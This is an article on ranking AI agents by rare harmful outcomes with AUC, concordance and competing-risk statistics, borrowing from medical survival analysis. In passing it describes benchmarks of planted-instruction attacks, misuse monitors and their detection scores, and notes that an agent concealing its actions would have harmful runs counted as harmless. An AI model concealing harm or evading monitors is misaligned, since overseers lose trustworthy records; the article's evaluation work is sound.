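# Ranking AI systems on rare harmful outcomes with AUC and concordance statistics

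## What is being ranked, and how can one failure keep another from happening?

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and the concordance index measure how well a score ranks cases by risk. Medical researchers use them to check a prediction formula against what later happened to patients. If the formula works, the people who fell ill mostly had higher scores than those who stayed well. Wolbers, Blanche and colleagues (2014) applied the concordance index to a formula for coronary heart disease in older women, who may well die of something else before developing it, in *Concordance for prognostic models with competing risks*.

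People who test AI systems have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it reads the conversation so far, writes a message or uses a tool, and reads the result. Agents occasionally cause serious harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 incidents from public reports, including the deletion of a company's production database. Evaluators want to know which systems are most likely to cause such harm, but most of the runs they record contain none. An agent may have done no harm because it is safe, or because it crashed at the fourth step, before it could do any. Similarly, if a patient dies of cancer at seventy, he never has the heart attack that the formula predicted for him at seventy-five, but that doesn't show that his heart was healthy.

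### Runs and their endings

A run is one complete execution of an AI system on one task. Each run is divided into steps, and the evaluator has to decide what counts as a step, such as a tool call, a message, or a full turn of conversation. This choice matters because a rate of harm per tool call is not comparable with a rate per minute. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found seventeen different units in use. Evaluators usually also set a budget, which is the largest number of steps a run may take.

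At each step of a run in Bouke's model, the agent may finish the task it had permission to do, stop safely by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a human, or produce an effect outside its permitted limits, which is the harmful event. Otherwise the run continues until its budget runs out. It continues even after a barrier has blocked a forbidden action, because the agent can try another way. Medical statisticians draw patients' histories in the same way. *Competing risks and the clinical community* has a diagram with arrows from one initial state to two "absorbing" states, which nobody leaves.

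A competing event is any ending other than harm that prevents the harmful event from occurring later in that run. Crashes and refusals are competing events. So are finished tasks, because an agent that has delivered its report and shut down at step 12 cannot delete a database at step 13. Statistical Horizons gives the example of a loan, which can no longer default once the borrower has paid it off early.

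A good outcome can also be a competing event in hospital data. *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* studies 478 patients at a hospital in Barcelona, with death in hospital as the outcome of interest, and treats discharge home as a competing event. Discharge rules out death in hospital but not death at home, so it counts as a competing event only because the investigators limited the outcome to deaths in hospital. The definition of harm matters in the same way for AI agents. If an agent installs a faulty script, finishes its task and shuts down, the script may destroy data a week later. An evaluator who counts such delayed damage as harm cannot treat the finished task as a competing event.

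The order of events also matters, because finishing a task prevents harm only if it happens first, and often it does not. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents in an office-like environment, the agent completed its task in 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs (97.38%). An evaluator who marked every completed run as harmless would have misclassified nearly all the unsafe runs. For a ranking, whichever event comes first determines how a run ended, regardless of what the agent did next.

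Some benchmarks distinguish between harmless endings. *V3AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, separately labels runs in which the agent completed the task, left it incomplete, or stopped because there was no safe way to complete it. Even these labels do not identify the cause, since an agent that stopped may have thought about safety, refused by reflex or got stuck. Software around the agent can also end a run. A monitor (a second system that reads what the agent does) adds a competing event if it can halt the run, as Bouke points out, but not if it only watches.

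### Harm that cannot happen and harm that nobody saw

Censoring means that observation stops before the run ends, so we don't know how the run ended. For example, if the logging service fails at step 7 while the agent keeps working, the log stops at step 7 and shows no harmful event. A run that crashed at step 7 leaves almost the same log, so people confuse censored runs with crashed ones.

In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) separate the two cases by going through the record interval by interval. In their example, a prostate cancer trial, a patient who dies of heart disease has a known zero under "died of prostate cancer" in every later interval, while a patient who drops out has blanks. Likewise, the crashed run has zeros under "harm" from step 7 to the end of the budget, and the run with the lost log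 has blanks. In the Barcelona data, patients transferred elsewhere were recorded as censored because the hospital could not observe the rest of their illness.

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, also distinguish censoring from a competing event by imagining a longer study. Censoring assumes that the event would eventually have been observed with enough follow-up. But someone who has died of cancer can't later die of heart disease, however long the study runs. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to draw survival curves, doesn't make this distinction. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* notes that the method treats every patient with no recorded event as censored, whether they were lost to follow-up, were still well when the study closed, or were removed from risk by another event.

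Sources differ on whether a run that reaches the end of its budget is censored. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded the step at which an agent first claimed a reward, and marked agents that had not claimed by step 20, the last one, as censored. Bouke also treats an exhausted budget as censoring. Young and colleagues do not count the planned end of a study as censoring, provided that the question concerns only what happens up to that point. These positions differ less than their terms suggest. If the horizon, meaning the last step at which outcomes count, is step 100, then a run that reaches step 100 without harm has a complete record. Harm might have come at step 130, but that would not affect a ranking with a horizon of 100.

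This works only if the budget is the same fixed number of steps for every run. Bouke requires this for estimating anything from the logs. If an evaluator halts runs that look hopeless, or sets the budget in money so that wordy agents get fewer steps, some runs will stop for reasons that may be related to harm.

According to Young and colleagues, whether a competing event leaves something unknown depends on the question. If the question is how often a system does harm when crashes can occur, a run that crashes before doing harm is known to be harmless. If the question is how often the system would do harm if it never crashed, that run's outcome is unknown, because the steps that would have followed never took place. They classify the crash as a censoring event for this second question.

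### Systems A and B

An invented example with round numbers illustrates the difficulty. Systems A and B each have a budget of 100 steps, and for each system the chances stay the same at every step until the run ends.

| | Harm at this step | Breakdown at this step | Run goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2% | 9.8% | 90% |
| System B | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% |

If we start 1,000 runs of each system, we expect 2 of A's runs to end in harm and 98 to break down at the first step, leaving 900. For B, we expect 1 run to end in harm and 9 to break down, leaving 990. The same percentages apply to the remaining runs at each later step, so after ten steps about 349 of A's runs are still going, compared with about 904 of B's. At the end of the budget, B has about 366 runs left and A very likely has none.

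At any given step, then, a run of A that is still going is twice as likely to do harm as a run of B. But most of A's runs end before they can do any, while B's runs go on for dozens of steps at the lower rate. Ranking the systems by chance of harm per step may therefore give a different order from ranking them by harmful runs per thousand, even with the same logs. If A's engineers fix the crashes and change nothing else, A will still have a 0.2% chance of harm at each step, but many more steps in which to do it.

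The puzzle also doesn't depend on A being bad software. If the event were "finishes the task" instead of "breaks down", A would be fast, and every number in the table would stay the same.

### Three tasks called ranking

Part of the confusion about AUC and concordance in AI evaluation comes from the word "ranking", which covers three different jobs.

One use is to grade a risk score. Each run gets a score for how likely it is to go wrong, and the statistic measures how well the scores rank runs that went wrong, or went wrong sooner, above the others. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, did this with conversations in which nine language models answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight follow-ups meant to make them change their answer. They fitted several statistical models to predict which conversations would fail earliest. The best had a concordance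 index of 0.874 and the weakest, a random survival forest, had 0.845 (random ordering would give 0.5). These figures grade the statistical models, not the nine language models, whose identity was just one of the predictors. The study had only one type of event, the first wrong answer, so no other event could prevent it. When another event can, as in Wolbers and colleagues' work on heart disease, their definition is that a good score should rank a woman who develops the disease above one who develops it later and above one who dies of something else.

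Two systems can also be compared directly, without a risk score. An evaluator pairs a run of A with a run of B, records which did harm first, and repeats this over many pairs. The share of decided pairs in which A's run did harm first is a kind of concordance in which the system's identity takes the place of the score. When harm is rare, most pairs contain none and so are undecided. Some of the remaining pairs are hard to score. If A's run crashed at step 6 and B's did harm at step 40, counting the pair against B would give A credit for crashing.

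The same problem arises when models are compared by their rates of harm instead of in pairs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ranked 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got a different order on each. One of the benchmarks, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The paper's InjecAgent score counted only valid outputs. The share of outputs that were valid ranged from 38.7% for one model to 100% for others, so a model that often produced unusable output was judged only on the rest.

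The remaining task is to rank monitors, or other predictors, by how well they detect harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of harmful and harmless runs. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and 0.99 on planted instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of only 0.52 on planted instructions, barely better than chance. These scores don't show whether the agent itself is dangerous, since a monitor can accurately detect harm from a very dangerous agent.

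Such an AUC also depends on which harmless runs the evaluator includes. For planted instructions, Pramod and colleagues used runs in which the agent refused the instruction and finished the user's task, so all their harmless runs have competing endings. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) includes a comparison limited to attacked runs, so a monitor can't score higher just by detecting the attack. The mix of harmful and harmless runs is also artificial. The split-request part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has 582 harmful runs and 583 harmless ones, although they note that misuse is rare in the real world.

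All three jobs require someone to have defined the harmful event and found it wherever it occurred, equally well for every system or monitor being compared. If an agent conceals what it did, its harmful runs are counted as harmless. Time must also be measured the same way in every run, with the same starting point, unit of step and horizon. Every ranking also includes a rule for runs that ended in a competing event, even if the rule is unwritten. For example, an evaluator who labels a crashed run "harmless" is applying such a rule.

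When observation of some runs stops early, the runs still under observation must represent them. Wolbers and colleagues assume that, among cases with the same starting characteristics, when observation stops is unrelated to the outcome. They also treat the cases as independent draws from one population, which for AI systems means runs on the kind of task the ranking will be used for. A thousand runs on the same ten tasks provide less information than a thousand independent runs would. The same is true of runs by agents that share an environment, because one agent's actions can change what the next one finds.

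## What do the AUC and the concordance index measure?

To compute either statistic, an evaluator compares runs in pairs and checks whether the run with the higher score had the worse outcome. To keep the counting simple, we assume for now that every log is complete and that each run either ends in the harmful event or continues without harm to its last step. No run crashes, refuses or finishes early.

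### Counting pairs

In this example, four runs each have a budget of ten steps. Before each run began, a predictor gave it a score, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.9 | Harm at step 3 |
| Run 2 | 0.4 | Harm at step 7 |
| Run 3 | 0.6 | No harm by step 10 |
| Run 4 | 0.2 | No harm by step 10 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as one half. Suppose runs 1 and 2 were harmful and runs 3 and 4 were harmless, which makes four pairs of a harmful and a harmless run. Run 1 scored higher than both harmless runs, and run 2 scored higher than run 4 but lower than run 3. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ordering gives 1.

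AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of harmful runs caught against the share of harmless runs flagged at every possible threshold. *A tutorial on evaluating time-varying discrimination accuracy for survival models used* (Bansal and Heagerty, 2017) builds the curve from thresholds. Suppose there are two harmful runs and two harmless ones. Flagging every run that scores above 0.5 catches one harmful run and also flags one harmless run. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both harmful runs without adding a false alarm. The area under the curve equals the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful run scores higher.

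The concordance index also uses the time of harm. A pair is comparable if we know which of the two runs did harm first. Runs 3 and 4 are not comparable, because neither did harm within ten steps and we don't know which would have done so sooner. That leaves five of the six pairs, which are the four used for the AUC and the pair of runs 1 and 2. Run 1 did harm before run 2 and had the higher score, so this pair is in the right order. In total, four of the five pairs are in the right order, so the concordance index is 0.80.

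The difference between 0.75 and 0.80 comes entirely from the pair of runs 1 and 2. The AUC at step 10 doesn't compare these runs with each other, because both are harmful. If the predictor had swapped their scores, giving run 1 a 0.4 and run 2 a 0.9, the AUC would still be 0.75, but the concordance index would fall to three of five, or 0.60. The order of the two harmful runs might matter to someone deciding which runs a human should watch first, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will delete a database at any point within its budget doesn't need it.

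### Setting a horizon

The AUC needs a cut-off time, because a run that is harmless at step 5 may be harmful by step 10. The time-dependent AUC makes the cut-off explicit. For a horizon *t*, and two runs drawn at random,

AUC(*t*) = P(run 1 has the higher score | run 1 did harm by *t*, run 2 did not),

with one half added for each tie in the scores. At step 5 only run 1 in the example has done harm, and its score is higher than the other three, so the AUC is 1.0. Run 2 counts as harmless here, although it does harm two steps later. The same scores therefore have an AUC of 1.0 at step 5 and 0.75 at step 10, and an AUC without a stated horizon is incomplete.

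Bansal and Heagerty call this the cumulative version because it counts all harmful runs up to the horizon. They also describe an incident version, which compares the runs that do harm at exactly one moment with those that have still done no harm afterwards. At step 3, run 1 ranks above all three other runs, so the incident AUC is 1.0. At step 7, run 2 ranks above only one of the two remaining runs, so the incident AUC is 0.5. The concordance index is a weighted average of these incident AUCs. The first uses three pairs and the second uses two, so the average is (3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.80, as before.

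An average of this kind can hide the fact that a score works well early and poorly later. Bansal and Heagerty therefore suggest restarting the calculation at several times, using only the cases that are still event-free. Their example is liver disease, where doctors repeatedly decide which patients are most likely to die soon without a transplant. A score that identifies deaths within 90 days may be much worse at identifying later ones. In the four-run example, restarting after step 5 leaves runs 2, 3 and 4, which the predictor ranks no better than chance.

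Concordance has a horizon too, usually written τ (tau). Breum and Martinussen (2025), in *Efficient nonparametric estimators of discrimination measures with censored survival data*, define the truncated concordance index as

C(τ) = P(run 1 has the higher score | run 1 did harm before run 2, and by τ).

Run 2 may do harm later or never. A concordance index has to be truncated, because no one can tell the order of events that happen after observation stops. With a budget of 100 steps, the index covers events up to step 100 at most, even if the evaluator doesn't mention this limit. In the example, truncating at step 5 leaves only the three pairs in which run 1 did harm first, and the index rises to 1.0.

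Gönen and Heller's similarly named concordance probability reverses the condition and is the probability that run 1 does harm first, given that run 1 has the higher score. The two measures are equal when there is no time horizon. With a horizon, according to Breum and Martinussen's formulas, the reversed measure equals the concordance index multiplied by the probability that at least one of the two runs does harm before the horizon. If 1% of runs do harm by then, even a perfect score has a reversed measure of only about 0.02, and an evaluator who mistook this for an ordinary concordance index would wrongly reject the score.

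Truncation doesn't deal with pairs whose events came close together. Devlin and Heller (2020), in *Concordance probability as a meaningful contrast across disparate survival times*, object that the usual index gives full weight to pairs of patients who died at nearly the same time, where the order means little. In their study of 271 men with advanced prostate cancer, a blood test that counts tumour cells had a concordance of 0.64 over all comparable pairs, but 0.78 over pairs whose survival differed by at least two years. The concordance of a second blood marker rose from 0.60 to 0.70, so the gap between the two markers also grew. With AI agents, few evaluators would care whether harm came at step 41 or step 43, yet the concordance index gives such a pair the same weight as one with harm at steps 3 and 90. Leaving out close pairs requires choosing a minimum gap, and that choice affects the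 result.

### Is concordance the wrong statistic for risk by a fixed time?

Many studies predict the risk of an event by a fixed time, such as death within five years, and evaluate the prediction with the concordance index (c-index). Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) argue in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* that this is a mistake. They also note that some authors use "c-index" for the AUC at a fixed time, so a value published under that name may be either statistic.

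They start from the minimal requirement that no score should get a higher grade than the true risk of each case by time *t*, given the same information. They call a statistic proper if it meets this requirement, and they prove that the AUC at time *t* always does.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, by treating flagging a run as a test of whether it will do harm by time *t*. By the lemma, the test that catches the most harmful runs at any given false-alarm rate flags those whose characteristics are most common among harmful runs relative to harmless ones. That ratio rises with the true risk, so flagging runs in order of true risk gives the highest possible curve at every point and the largest area under it.

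The same lemma applies to each incident AUC, except that the best score is now the hazard, which for AI runs is the per-step harm rate at that moment. Concordance is an average of incident AUCs, so a score maximizes it if it orders the cases by hazard at every moment. When a single ordering does this, the true risk by time *t* gives the same ordering, and concordance is proper. Systems A and B, with their breakdowns removed, meet this condition because A's per-step harm rate is twice B's at every step. If one kind of run is riskier early on and another later, the hazards cross and concordance is no longer guaranteed to be proper.

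Blanche and colleagues construct a case where a wrong model gets a higher concordance index than the true risks. A marker affects when people have the event, but everyone's risk of having it by time 1 is about 63%, whatever their marker value. Ranking people by true risk therefore ties everyone, which gives a concordance of 50%. A Cox model (the standard regression for survival data) that uses the marker gets 61.9%, or 67.9% if follow-up stops at time 1. The AUC at time 1 is 50% for both the model and the true risks.

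Differences also appear in real data, although the true risks there are unknown. Blanche and colleagues fitted Cox models to five medical data sets, predicted five-year risk, and computed each statistic.

| Data set | AUC at 5 years | Concordance up to 5 years | Concordance over full follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 0.892 | 0.834 | 0.771 (13.1 years) |
| Lymphoma | 0.640 | 0.613 | 0.637 (31.1 years) |
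| Breast cancer | 0.754 | 0.682 | 0.678 (7.3 years) |
| Stroke | 0.755 | 0.702 | 0.686 (11.7 years) |
| Kidney cancer | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.672 (17.0 years) |

Concordance and the AUC differ little when harm is rare. In each comparable pair up to a horizon, either one run did harm and the other didn't, or both did. The two statistics are the same calculation on the first kind of pair, so they can differ only because of pairs in which both runs did harm. If a fraction *p* of runs do harm by the horizon, Breum and Martinussen's definitions imply that such pairs make up *p*/(2 − *p*) of all comparable pairs. In the constructed example, *p* is 63%, so these pairs are 46% of the total. If 1% of runs do harm, they are only 0.5% of the total, and the two statistics cannot differ by more than 0.005.

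Suppose an agent does all its harm in the first 50 steps on half of its tasks and in the last 50 on the other half, and that the risk of harm by step 100 is the same for both kinds of task. A score that ranks early-harm tasks above late-harm tasks doesn't help predict harm by step 100, so its AUC is 0.5. But among pairs in which both runs did harm, its concordance is 0.75, because half of these pairs mix the two kinds of task and are always in the right order, and the other half have tied scores. The overall concordance index is 0.615 when 63% of runs do harm and 0.501 when 1% do.

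For rare harm, the objection is correct but has little effect as long as concordance stops at the same horizon as the prediction. In the kidney cancer data, the two statistics nearly coincide at five years, but concordance over the full 17 years is 0.14 lower. The objection also matters more if an evaluator fills the test set with harmful runs. If half the runs are harmful, a third of comparable pairs contain two harmful runs, and the worthless score in the agent example would reach 0.583. A difference of 0.002 between two predictors might still come from the order of harm among harmful runs. The AUC at the horizon has none of these problems and is no harder to compute, so it is the safer choice for ranking the risk of harm by a fixed step. Blanche and colleagues don't object to using concordance when the question is about the order of events.

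*An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) describes both the AUC and the concordance index as "not proper". It seems to disagree with Blanche and colleagues about the AUC largely because they use different standards for "proper". Blanche and colleagues require only that no score has a higher AUC than the true risk. Many scores can tie with the true risk, including any that ranks cases in the same order but gets every probability wrong. Someone evaluating the predicted probabilities themselves would want those scores to rate worse than the true risk.

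*A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (2022) also tries to fix concordance, by basing it on hazards. It tests the new index on 100 simulated data sets, where the candidate models include the one that generated the data. The new index almost always selected that model, although it couldn't distinguish it from another model whose hazards had the same order. A widely used index that compares predicted survival curves consistently selected a wrong model.

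### One model, several values

Evaluators may get different concordance values from the same predictions if they use different software. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *The C-index Multiverse*, fitted five survival models to the records of 1,937 breast cancer patients, of whom 1,125 died, and computed concordance with several R and Python packages. The ranking of the models changed with the package. DeepHit, a neural network, came last with the R package pec, at 0.591, and first with the Python package pycox, at 0.660. The concordance of the other four models changed by less than 0.02.

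Most of the DeepHit gap comes from two different definitions of the concordance index. Each model predicts a curve for each patient, showing the chance of surviving to each time. For pec, Sierra and colleagues first reduced the curve to one number, the expected survival time up to a limit. Pycox compares two patients' curves at the time the first of them died. If the curves cross, the two methods may put the same pair in opposite orders. DeepHit's training rewards correct ordering by pycox's method, which Sierra and colleagues think is the likely reason for its high value in pycox.

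Software packages also differ in their default settings. Some weight the pairs to make up for patients who dropped out of observation, and others don't. Some truncate at a horizon only if the user sets one. The pysurvival package reports the larger of the concordance and one minus the concordance, so a score that ranks runs almost backwards, with a true concordance of 0.2, would appear as 0.8.

Packages also treat ties differently. In the breast cancer data, this changed the reported values by at most 0.0014, because the patients' recorded times and predicted risks were rarely equal. Ties matter more for agent runs, because steps are whole numbers and every unharmed run ends at the same last step. If one run does harm at step 100 and another reaches step 100 unharmed, the first is the worse run. Most packages count this pair, but the R package survC1 drops it because the times are equal.

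Tied scores cause bigger trouble when an evaluator uses concordance to compare systems directly, with the system's identity as the score. Suppose A does harm twice as often as B, harm is rare, and there are equal numbers of runs. Every run of A gets the higher score, so any two runs of the same system are tied, and these make up half of the comparable pairs. The value then depends on what the software does with them:

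- If tied pairs stay in the total and earn nothing, as in the original method in pycox, the result is 0.33.
- If they earn one half, as in most packages, it is 0.58.
- If they drop out, which the SurvivalEVAL package allows, it is 0.67.

A reader who saw only the first figure would conclude that B was more dangerous. Sierra and colleagues also worry about deliberate misuse, because a researcher can try several versions and publish the one that favours a new model. They recommend using the same implementation for every model in a comparison and describing how it works. For agent runs, that description should include at least the horizon, the treatment of ties in steps and scores, and the package version.

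### Base rates and calibration

The AUC compares harmful and harmless runs in pairs, one of each, so it does not depend on how common harmful runs are. A score can have an AUC of 0.80 both on a system that does harm in 1 run in 100 and on a system that does harm in 1 run in 10,000, even though the second does harm a hundredth as often.

A score with an AUC of 0.80 typically has a threshold at which it flags 70% of harmful runs and 25% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 runs of the first system, it would flag 70 of the 100 harmful runs and 2,475 harmless ones, so about one flag in 36 would be correct. On the second system, only about one in 3,600 would be correct, so a human reviewer would soon stop reading the flags.

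Because the AUC ignores the base rate, an evaluator can add many harmful runs to a test set without changing it, provided that both the harmful and the harmless runs are typical of their kind. That makes it reasonable for Pramod and colleagues to test monitors on nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs. The concordance index can change, because adding harmful runs also increases the share of pairs in which both runs did harm.

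Neither statistic measures calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If every predicted probability is divided by 100, both statistics stay the same because no pair changes its order. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* gives an example in which the concordance index is a perfect 1 even though the predicted event times are far from the actual ones.

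da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, looked for this problem in published models outside medicine. One of the three models they reproduced predicts hard-drive failure and had a reported concordance of 0.958. The observed risk of failure was nevertheless higher than the average prediction, by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months, 1.3 at 24 and 2.1 at 36. For a harmful event that occurs in 1% of runs, an error of 1.2 points would be larger than the entire risk.

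The study by da Silva and Alvares has limits. They added the hard-drive comparison in response to peer review and did not claim that their three models were typical. The results did not support two of their five preregistered hypotheses, including the one about inverted model rankings. The results are better evidence that a high concordance index can coexist with poor calibration than that it leads people to choose the wrong model. Da Silva and Alvares also cite a survey of 92 papers on survival models from 2023 to 2025, most of which reported the concordance index alone. *Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm* repeats the standard advice to report calibration and overall accuracy as well.

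A predictor used to rank AI systems needs to be well calibrated for each one. Suppose it gives system A's runs an average risk of 1% and system B's runs an average of 2%. If its probabilities are well calibrated for both systems, B is more harmful. If they are too low for A and too high for B, A may be more harmful, even if the predictor has an excellent AUC on each system separately.

### Sorting runs and sorting systems

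A score can sort runs well and still be useless for sorting systems. Suppose simplified versions of A and B never break down, and each get as many hard tasks as easy ones. On hard tasks, A does harm in 2% of runs and B in 1%. On easy tasks, the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, so A does harm twice as often as B on both kinds of task.

Suppose a score depends only on whether the task is hard. About 95% of the harmful runs are on hard tasks, compared with about half of the harmless ones, so the score has an AUC of 0.73 when the evaluator pools all the runs. But A and B did the same tasks, so their average scores are identical. The table compares this score with two others.

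| What the score uses | Pooled AUC | Order of the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty only | 0.73 | A and B equal |
| System only | 0.58 | A worse than B |
| Both | 0.77 | A worse than B |

An evaluator who used pooled AUC to choose between the first two scores would pick the one that cannot rank the systems over the one that ranks them correctly. This happens because difficulty changes the risk by a factor of 20 in this example, while the choice of system changes it by a factor of 2. Much of the high concordance that Li and colleagues found in their pooled conversations may likewise come from telling easy conversations from hard ones.

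Statisticians have a similar problem with clustered data, such as patients in different hospitals. They calculate concordance separately for pairs of patients from the same hospital (within-group) and pairs from different hospitals (between-group). The overall concordance is the average of the two, weighted by the number of pairs. If the groups are AI systems, within-group concordance shows how well the score predicts which runs of one system will go wrong, but not which system is worse.

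The between-group figure doesn't show whether a score ranks the systems correctly. In the example, the difficulty score also gets 0.73 on pairs with one run of A and one of B. A harmful run of either system was probably on a hard task, and a harmless run of the other was on an easy task about half the time. The score orders such pairs correctly because the tasks differ, regardless of which system did the harm.

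One remedy is to compare only runs of different systems on the same task. The difficulty score then ties on every pair and drops to 0.5, while the system score gets 0.67. Another remedy is to treat each system as a single case and check whether the system with the higher average score also has the higher observed rate of harm. With two systems there is only one pair, so the score is either right or wrong. The 18 models that Wang and colleagues ranked form 153 pairs, though the observed rates may be too uncertain to order every pair.

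The mix of tasks affects the pooled AUC even when the score and the systems stay the same. White and Rapsomaniki, in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, consider a related difficulty in medicine, where a study's design can control how common a predictor is among the patients. Evaluators of AI systems have this control whenever they choose the tasks. In the example, the difficulty score would have a pooled AUC of 0.80 if 10% of the tasks were hard and 0.55 if 90% were.

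An uneven mix can also reverse a ranking based on the plain rate of harm. If 10% of A's tasks were hard and 90% of B's were, A would do harm in 0.29% of its runs and B in about 0.91%. B would then look three times as harmful as A, although A does harm twice as often on any given task.

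## Which risk should the ranking follow?

A comparison of two systems on the same tasks is still unfair if one system's runs end much sooner than the other's. System A is twice as likely as system B to do harm at any given step, but its runs average about ten steps, compared with about 63 for B. An evaluator could rank them by the chance of harm at each step, by the share of runs that end in harm, or by the share that would end in harm if no run broke down.

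### From one step to a whole run

The per-step harm rate, *e*, is the probability that a run does harm at a given step if it has not already ended. Statisticians call this the cause-specific hazard. The total chance of ending at a step, *h*, is *e* plus the chances of all the competing events. For A, *e* is 0.002 and *h* is 0.1. For B, *e* is 0.001 and *h* is 0.01.

The cumulative incidence is the probability that a run ends in harm by a horizon *K*, with the competing events left in place. To do harm at step 3, a run must get through steps 1 and 2 without ending in any way, and then do harm. Adding up these probabilities for every step gives the formula that Bouke uses for agents:

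*F*(*K*) = *e*₁ + (1 − *h*₁)*e*₂ + (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)*e*₃ + … , up to the term for step *K*.

If the rates stay constant, each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − *h*, and the series adds up to

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*)[1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

The term in brackets is the probability that the run has ended by step *K*, and *e*/*h* is the share of endings that are harmful. For A, 2 endings in 100 are harmful and almost every run has ended by step 100, so the cumulative incidence is 2.0%. For B, 1 ending in 10 is harmful, but only 63% of runs have ended by then, so the cumulative incidence is 6.3%.

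The net risk is the probability that harm would occur by the horizon if the competing events were removed. If breakdowns never happened and the harm rates stayed the same, a run would get through *K* steps without harm with probability (1 − *e*)^*K*, so the net risk is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*K*.

| | Per-step harm rate | Cumulative incidence by step 100 | Net risk by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
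| System B | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.5% |

B is about three times as harmful as A by cumulative incidence, and about half as harmful by net risk.

The exact net risk depends on which event is assumed to come first within a step. Young and colleagues put the competing event first in each step and calculate the harm rate only among those who escaped it. A's harm rate is then 0.2 out of 90.2, or 0.222%, and its net risk is 19.9%. B's net risk is 9.6%, so the order stays the same.

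The order by cumulative incidence also depends on the horizon. A's is higher up to step 18, because harm occurs early in its runs, and B's is higher from step 19 onwards. Bouke also solves the formula for *K* to find the largest budget that keeps the cumulative incidence within a chosen limit. With a limit of 1%, A may run for 6 steps and B for 10. With a limit of 3%, B may run for 35 steps and A for any number, since A's risk never exceeds 2%. These budgets are only valid if the rates don't change with the budget, and an agent that can track its remaining steps may behave differently as they run out.

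A change in one event's rate also changes the cumulative incidence of the others. *Competing risks and the clinical community* shows this with a hypothetical trial in which patients on placebo die of the disease at twice the rate they die of other causes. By the formula, a third of them eventually die of other causes. A treatment that halves the disease's death rate and leaves the rate of other deaths unchanged raises that share to a half. Even a treatment that cuts the disease's death rate by 40% and the rate of other deaths by 20% raises it to 40%, because patients who survive the disease have more time to die of something else. Fixing A's crashes would raise its share of harmful runs for the same reason.

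### Which decision each figure serves

An operator who will use the systems as they are and abandon any run that breaks down needs the cumulative incidence at the budget they will set. Out of 1,000 runs of each system, about 20 of A's and 63 of B's would end in harm. *Competing risks and the clinical community* gives similar advice for medicine, recommending absolute risks for prognosis and treatment decisions, and cause-specific hazards for research into what causes a disease.

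But many operators would restart a broken run. Suppose the software restarts A at the next step whenever it breaks down. A then runs at all 100 steps, with a 0.2% chance of harm at each, so its risk of harm by step 100 is 18.1%. This equals its net risk, even though A still breaks down. The calculation assumes that a new run is as likely to do harm at its next step as one already under way.

A developer who is about to repair the breakdowns needs to know the risk after the repair, which equals the net risk only if the repair is complete. Halving A's breakdown rate to 4.9% would raise its cumulative incidence from 2.0% to 3.9%, and cutting the rate to B's 0.9% would raise the incidence to 12.2%. Removing the breakdowns entirely would raise it to 18.1%. Most of the added risk comes from the last part of the repair, so a developer who tests a half-repaired version may badly underestimate the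 risk of the finished one.

A regulator may want to compare systems at equal exposure, as road-safety statistics do by counting deaths per mile. A thousand runs of A take about 10,000 steps and do harm 20 times, while a thousand runs of B take about 63,000 steps and do harm 63 times. The per-step harm rates are therefore 2 per thousand steps for A and 1 for B. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* likewise favours cause-specific rates for comparing how fast a side effect occurs on a new drug and its comparator, but warns that they don't suit every research question.

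The per-step rate can mislead even a regulator, because it describes only the runs that are still going. Young and colleagues point out that two hazards may differ only because different patients have survived under each treatment. Suppose two versions of an agent both have a 0.2% chance of harm per step on hard tasks and 0.02% on easy ones, and half their tasks are hard. One version also breaks down at 9.8% of steps on hard tasks, and the other never breaks down. After 30 steps, the fragile version has few hard tasks left, so its average harm rate is about 0.03% per step, compared with 0.11% for the sturdy one. The fragile version therefore looks four times as safe, although both have the same per-step risk on any given task. An evaluator who has recorded which tasks are hard can avoid this error by comparing the rates separately for hard and easy tasks.

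Reporting one quantity under the name of another is a common error. Da Silva and Alvares note that treating early repayment of a loan as censoring gives a Kaplan–Meier estimate of default risk that is never lower and usually higher than the estimate that allows for repayment. With A's logs, this mistake would raise the reported risk from 2.0% to 18.1%. *Competing risks and the clinical community* reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals and found Kaplan–Meier estimates of this kind in 24.

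### Credit for finishing quickly

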